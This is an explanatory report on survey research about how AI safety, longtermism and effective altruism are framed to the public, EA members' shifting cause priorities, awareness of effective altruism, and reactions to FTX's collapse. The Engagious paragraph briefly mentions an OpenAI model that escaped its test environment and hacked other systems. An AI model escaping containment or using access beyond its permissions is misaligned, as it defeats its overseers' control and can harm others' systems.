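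For the second study, the team divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group rated names such as "longtermism", another rated descriptions without the names, and the third rated both together. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. Presumably they didn't know what the names meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without a description. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, so its unfamiliar name ending in "-ism" isn't the only reason it was unpopular. But its description mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different description might have done better.

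In the third study, about 1,200 UK adults rated names together with descriptions. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, with pandemic preparedness close behind. Effective giving averaged 5.65, about the same as effective altruism and climate change action. Longtermism came last at 4.75, but this was still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people mildly liked it. The probability of superiority for AI safety over longtermism was about .78.

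Traders on Manifold, an online prediction market, did not expect AI safety to do well, though people who follow these debates might have. Moss set up six markets on the results, and the traders favoured the wrong answer in four. For example, they gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety, and effective altruism a 67% chance of beating global catastrophic risk reduction. These mistakes are a good reason not to assume that the results were obvious, but they are not strong evidence that the traders forecast badly. The traders were never very confident, and if their probabilities had been accurate, we would still expect about two wrong answers out of six. All four mistakes also concerned the UK study, so one unusual sample could account for several of them.

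The team called these studies pilots and urged readers not to rely on them too heavily. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and the first study used just two descriptions of each cause. Most respondents rated many items side by side, so their answers were partly comparisons, whereas in ordinary life someone might come across only one of these ideas. Liking is also a weak test, because people can like AI safety without giving anything up, and few would say they wanted AI to be unsafe. A high rating doesn't show that a description would change anyone's beliefs, let alone get them to donate or write to a politician.

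Moss's *Framing EA* (2025) reports follow-up tests with more practical questions, such as whether a tagline made people want to learn more, but these covered effective altruism (EA), not AI. Moss planned to compare AI framings with general EA framings next, according to *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, the project's page on the charitable funding site Manifund. The posts listed on Moss's forum page, which run to January 2026, include no results from that comparison.

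### Do warnings about extinction persuade people?

The team's earlier message tests, which are sometimes taken as evidence that the public is hard to persuade about AI risk, didn't include a message about AI risk itself. Most of the tests were private, but the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, described some of the results in 2022. Messages about unforeseen disasters and about the future of people's grandchildren did well. When people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. MacAskill didn't think the ranking meant very much, and it dates from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used anything similar.

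Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so nobody could rate everything highly. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth out of six.

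This is compatible with the high score for AI safety in Rethink Priorities' UK study, which compared AI safety with ideas such as longtermism and effective giving. Here, existential risk was compared with other harms from AI, and some theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. Three messages per theme is also very few. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. The aim was to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but nobody measured whether people did so.

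Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for why existential risk did poorly. One is that people avoid reminders of death. This doesn't fit their results very well, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better, and people in their focus groups associated the theme of children with teenagers' suicides. Their suggestion that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives is more convincing.

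Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that campaigners could bring up extinction late in a message instead of leaving it out. Engagious, a message-testing firm, had liberal and conservative focus groups react to messages on AI risk in July and August 2026. The argument for safety guardrails that worked across both groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then turned to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophe. The order may matter because a real incident counters the objection that AI isn't a threat yet.

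Experiments on news headlines provide better evidence of persuasion, because they measure what people believe after reading the headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three such experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. So warnings about extinction can persuade people even if they find other warnings more compelling.

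Longer arguments may have a larger effect, at least on people willing to listen to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and they answered the second survey straight after hearing the case for it. Most Americans start with a much lower estimate, and the survey doesn't show whether the increase lasted.

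## What do the surveys show about effective altruists' priorities and the public's view of them?

People in effective altruism now rate AI risk about as highly as global health and poverty, which was the clear favourite in 2015. Some members changed their minds, but the surveys can't show how much of the shift came from that and how much from people joining or leaving. Only 1–2% of US adults seem to know what effective altruism is, and most of those people like it. The damage from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promoted the movement, is easier to detect among members than among the public.

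### Who answers the EA Survey

Anyone can take the EA Survey. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with the community, "however loosely". The main section took about ten minutes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the community, gave one respondent a $1,000 prize to donate to charity.

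Manifund's *2024 version of the EA Survey* lists the survey's planned outreach channels, including forums, social media, local groups and EA organisations. In 2022, 29% of respondents reached the survey through the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and 21% through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Another 12% used a link shared by an earlier respondent.

Most of these channels reach people who already follow the community closely. In 2022, 55% of respondents rated their own engagement 4 or 5 out of 5, which the team counts as high. The team thinks the survey underrepresents casual members, but nobody knows by how much because no census of effective altruists exists. For the same reason, the team can't weight the results as it does in its national polls.

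Effective altruists are too rare to study through ordinary polls of the general public. Among the roughly 6,000 Americans in the team's 2022 awareness survey, Moss thought that at most one to three had any real engagement with effective altruism. At that rate, finding 300 such people would take between 600,000 and 1.8 million respondents.

The team can check how much a result depends on how respondents found the survey. For example, when it excluded everyone who came through 80,000 Hours, the share naming 80,000 Hours as important to them fell only from 51% to 45%. But these checks can't account for people whom none of the survey's recruitment channels reached.

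The question about priorities asks how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. The options are:

1. No resources
2. Some resources, but not a priority
3. Significant resources, but less than the top priorities
4. A near-top priority
5. The top priority

Respondents can give more than one cause the top rating, and in 2019 about one in six of those who named a top priority did so.

### How AI risk caught up with global poverty

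Global poverty was the top priority among effective altruists by a wide margin in 2015. Rethink Charity, the nonprofit that then published the survey, reported that in 2019 fewer respondents chose AI risk as their top priority than chose either global poverty or climate change. But AI risk had a higher average rating than climate change because more people rated it near the top.

Counting top-priority answers also made concern about catastrophe look weaker than it was, because people who prioritised catastrophic risks were divided between AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and other threats. When Rethink Charity made people choose a single broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, the largest share for any area.

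By 2022, when about 3,000 effective altruists rated the causes, AI risk, global poverty and biosecurity were almost level. In 2024, with about 1,850 ratings, AI risk and global health tied for first. AI risk was a top priority for 35% and global health for 30%, and about 70% rated each at least a near-top priority. Animal welfare, which has also risen steadily, was a top priority for 21%. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that climate change divided respondents, with over a third rating it near the top and a similar share thinking it should get little or nothing.

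AI risk and global health tied in 2024, but highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher and global health lower than the others did. Global health would probably have ranked first if a larger share of respondents had been less engaged.

The 2022 results show roughly how much this matters. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to causes that the team classed as longtermist, such as AI and biosecurity, and 13% only to "neartermist" causes, such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, who made up 45% of the sample, the figures were 26% and 31%. Longtermist causes led by about 17 points in the full sample, but if 80% of the real community were less engaged, the lead would be only about 3 points.

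One reader objected that the engagement scale favours people who work in EA organisations, so someone who donates to malaria charities can count as less engaged despite being just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but had found the same pattern with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give part of their income to effective charities, leaned further towards longtermist causes than people who hadn't.

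### Is AI risk a longtermist cause?

People who prioritise AI risk tend to share certain philosophical views. The 2022 survey asked about four of them:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
| I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% |
| I'm roughly risk-neutral, even if I'm then more likely to have no impact | 37% | 41% |
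| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |

A risk-neutral person would value a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives as much as saving ten for certain. Average agreement with the four statements correlated at .55 with preferring longtermist causes to neartermist ones, accounting for about 30% of the variation in that preference. In 2024, the same views were more strongly associated with support for AI work than with support for reducing other existential risks.

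But someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it without caring about the distant future. When a reader made this point about the 2024 results, Moss replied that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. This is weak evidence, because the survey labelled that option "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which a person who feared being killed by AI in 2030 would also have chosen.

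Moss's other point was stronger. People who agreed that the long-term future matters most did rate AI risk higher, but average agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating rose, so growing belief in longtermism probably doesn't explain the recent increase. Rapid progress in AI is a more likely reason, though the survey didn't ask people why they had changed their ratings.

### Dividing up the money

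In a supplementary survey in December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 people said how they would divide resources between causes. On average they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks and 5.1% to wild animals, with the rest going to other causes. Global health got more than any other single cause, but AI and other existential risks together got 39%. As in 2019, which cause ranks first depends on how finely the survey divides them.

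The 2024 survey used broader categories. On average, respondents gave a little over a third of resources to longtermist causes, about the same to helping people in the near term, and about a quarter to animals. These figures are approximate because the published averages add up to more than 100%.

A 2024 survey by the technology company AE Studio seems to contradict the EA Survey. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists considered AI risk less "promising" than global health and animal welfare, and were slightly negative about the movement's shift towards longtermism.

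Moss disputed the first conclusion and suggested that the wording might explain the results. "Promising" could suggest a new cause with room to grow, although Moss admitted that this hardly describes global health. AE Studio also asked whether longtermist causes should be the movement's "primary focus", and someone who ranks AI first might not want the movement to have a primary focus at all. The EA Survey is the better guide to priorities because it asks about them directly and has several times as many respondents. AE Studio's results are still useful because they suggest that people can favour AI work themselves without being happy about how the movement came to favour it.

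### Did members change their minds?

Each EA Survey covers whoever responds that year, so AI's average rating could rise because members changed their minds, because newcomers already cared about AI, or because people who cared more about global poverty left.

Some members did change their priorities. *Have EA priorities changed over time* describes a shift away from global poverty among 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. In 2019, Rethink Charity asked 1,944 people whether they had changed cause since joining, and 42% said they had. Of those who named their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty. The 2019 answers relied on memory, and neither group included people who had left the movement.

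In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in effective altruism over the previous year. Moss thinks it quite possible that people leaving over such disagreements partly explains why highly engaged members favour longtermist causes.

The share of highly engaged respondents grew from 44% to 55% between 2019 and 2022, but this probably explains little of the rise in AI's average rating. Even if highly engaged people rated AI a full point higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, an increase of 11 percentage points in their share would add only 0.11 to the average. AI's rating also rose within both groups. However, the less engaged respondents in 2022 were not necessarily the same people as in 2019, so people joining and leaving could explain some of the rise within each group.

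The best way to find out more would be to follow individuals from 2022 to 2024. Moss has already done this for political views, after a reader suspected that left-wing members had dropped out. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents couldn't be matched to a 2024 response, but this was no more common among people on the left than in the centre. The same analysis of cause ratings would show how far the matched respondents had changed their minds about AI, and could show whether the unmatched ones had rated AI lower in 2022. Some of the unmatched will just have skipped the survey, which had about 3,600 respondents in 2022 and about 2,100 in 2024.

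### How many Americans have heard of effective altruism?

People often say they have heard of things they haven't, especially if the names are made of familiar words. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes how the team dealt with this in an April 2022 survey of 6,130 US adults.

Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a long list, which included 19 items unrelated to effective altruism to keep respondents from guessing the survey's subject. Those who picked "effective altruism" then explained what they thought it meant, and the team graded their explanations by hand. An explanation met the stringent standard if someone who had never come across the movement would be very unlikely to give it, for example if it mentioned using evidence to decide where to donate. Vaguer explanations that still suggested familiarity met only the permissive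 standard.

About 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but an estimated 6.7% actually had on the permissive standard and 2.6% on the stringent one. Even these estimates were probably too high, because many people could work out a decent definition from the words "effective" and "altruism", and some may have looked one up. The list of terms also included "gastronomic realism", a real but very obscure philosophical term. Only 2.8% of all respondents claimed to know it, compared with 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard. Removing everyone who claimed to know it would have lowered both estimates by about a tenth.

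The survey also tested whether differences in awareness explain why most effective altruists are men. About 3% of men and 2% of women met the stringent standard for awareness. Rethink Priorities calculated that the community would be about 60% male if people joined in proportion to awareness. It was about 69% male in 2024, so men must also be more likely to join once they have heard of it, to stay, or to answer the community survey.

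In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. The team replied that this figure was very unlikely to be true. In its own survey that October, 16% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 3% passed the checks, and about 1% passed a stricter version.

For the second wave of Pulse, in early 2025, Rethink Priorities estimated that 12% of US adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. Only 1–2% met the permissive standard for familiarity with it, and about 1% met the stringent one. As a check, the survey also asked about "Globally neutral advocacy", a term the team had invented, and 8% claimed to have heard of it. Fewer people, 5%, claimed to have heard of longtermism, so even they may not have known what it was.

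Awareness of effective altruism on the permissive standard seems to have fallen from 6.7% to 1–2% in three years, but much of the drop could be due to changes in method. In 2022 the team asked everyone who picked the term to explain it. In Pulse it asked only those who said they had at least a basic understanding, so people who had heard of effective altruism but weren't sure what it meant could no longer count as aware. Pulse also used a different panel. Within Pulse, where the method stayed the same, awareness didn't reliably change between 2024 and 2025.

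### What the public thinks after FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, so many members feared that the public would turn against the movement.

Most people don't know enough about effective altruism to connect it with FTX. In early 2025, 16% of Americans had heard of FTX, many times more than knew what effective altruism was. In another of the team's surveys, reported in a comment under *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA*, only 18 of the 233 people who had encountered effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when they explained what it was or where they had come across it.

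In the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of people who knew about effective altruism had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX were less favourable. Among people who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't.

The scandal may well have caused some of that gap, but people who have heard of FTX probably also follow the news more closely, and may have read other criticism of the movement. The numbers are also small, since 1% of Pulse's 5,600 respondents is 56 people.

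The grading itself could create a gap in opinion between people who had heard of FTX and those who hadn't. Under the stringent standard, mentioning a scandal linked to effective altruism counted as evidence of having heard of it. Someone who knew the movement only as Bankman-Fried's philosophy could pass, and would probably have a low opinion of it. Such people would lower the average rating among those who had heard of FTX, even if FTX hadn't changed the mind of anyone who already knew about effective altruism. To measure the effect on existing opinions, the team would need ratings from the same people before and after the collapse.

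Rethink Priorities also showed a short description of effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it. Of these, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. The description was flattering, since few people object to using evidence to do good, but it mentioned AI among the movement's concerns. Opinion was slightly less positive than in 2024, especially among Republicans. The FTX scandal probably doesn't explain the drop, because these people hadn't heard of the movement and the scandal was more than two years old.

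### What members think after FTX

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports on 1,312 members of the effective altruism community who answered questions in December 2022 about FTX's collapse. They remembered being about half a point more satisfied with the community before the collapse, on a ten-point scale. The main EA Survey had opened before the news broke, and people who answered it afterwards were less satisfied than those who had answered earlier, at every level of engagement.

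The crisis left 58% of members with concerns about organisations such as CEA, while only 25% had concerns about the movement's principles. Almost a third said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Members who favoured longtermist causes were less worried on every question than those who favoured global poverty and mental health.

Average satisfaction was 6.99 shortly after the collapse and 6.77 a year later, when 398 people answered a follow-up survey. Among respondents the team could match across the two surveys, it fell by about 0.4, though the true change could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.9. In the follow-up, people recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, but they had rated it 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more details had emerged. The half-point fall that members remembered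 in 2022 might be inaccurate for similar reasons.

The average was 7.11 in the 2024 EA Survey, close to the 7.16 across the whole 2022 survey. That suggests the fall was mostly temporary, but the most disillusioned members may have stopped answering. The follow-up survey also recruited people through fewer channels, which could have made its average unusually low.

A year after FTX collapsed, 304 people gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the effective altruism community. Of these, 13% named FTX as very important, while 22% named the way the community chooses between causes. Most of the second group said there was too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. In the 2024 survey, people who rated AI risk higher tended to be more satisfied with the community, while those who made global health their top priority were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling rating. If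 dissatisfied supporters of global health are more likely to leave, AI's average rating will keep rising even if nobody changes their mind.
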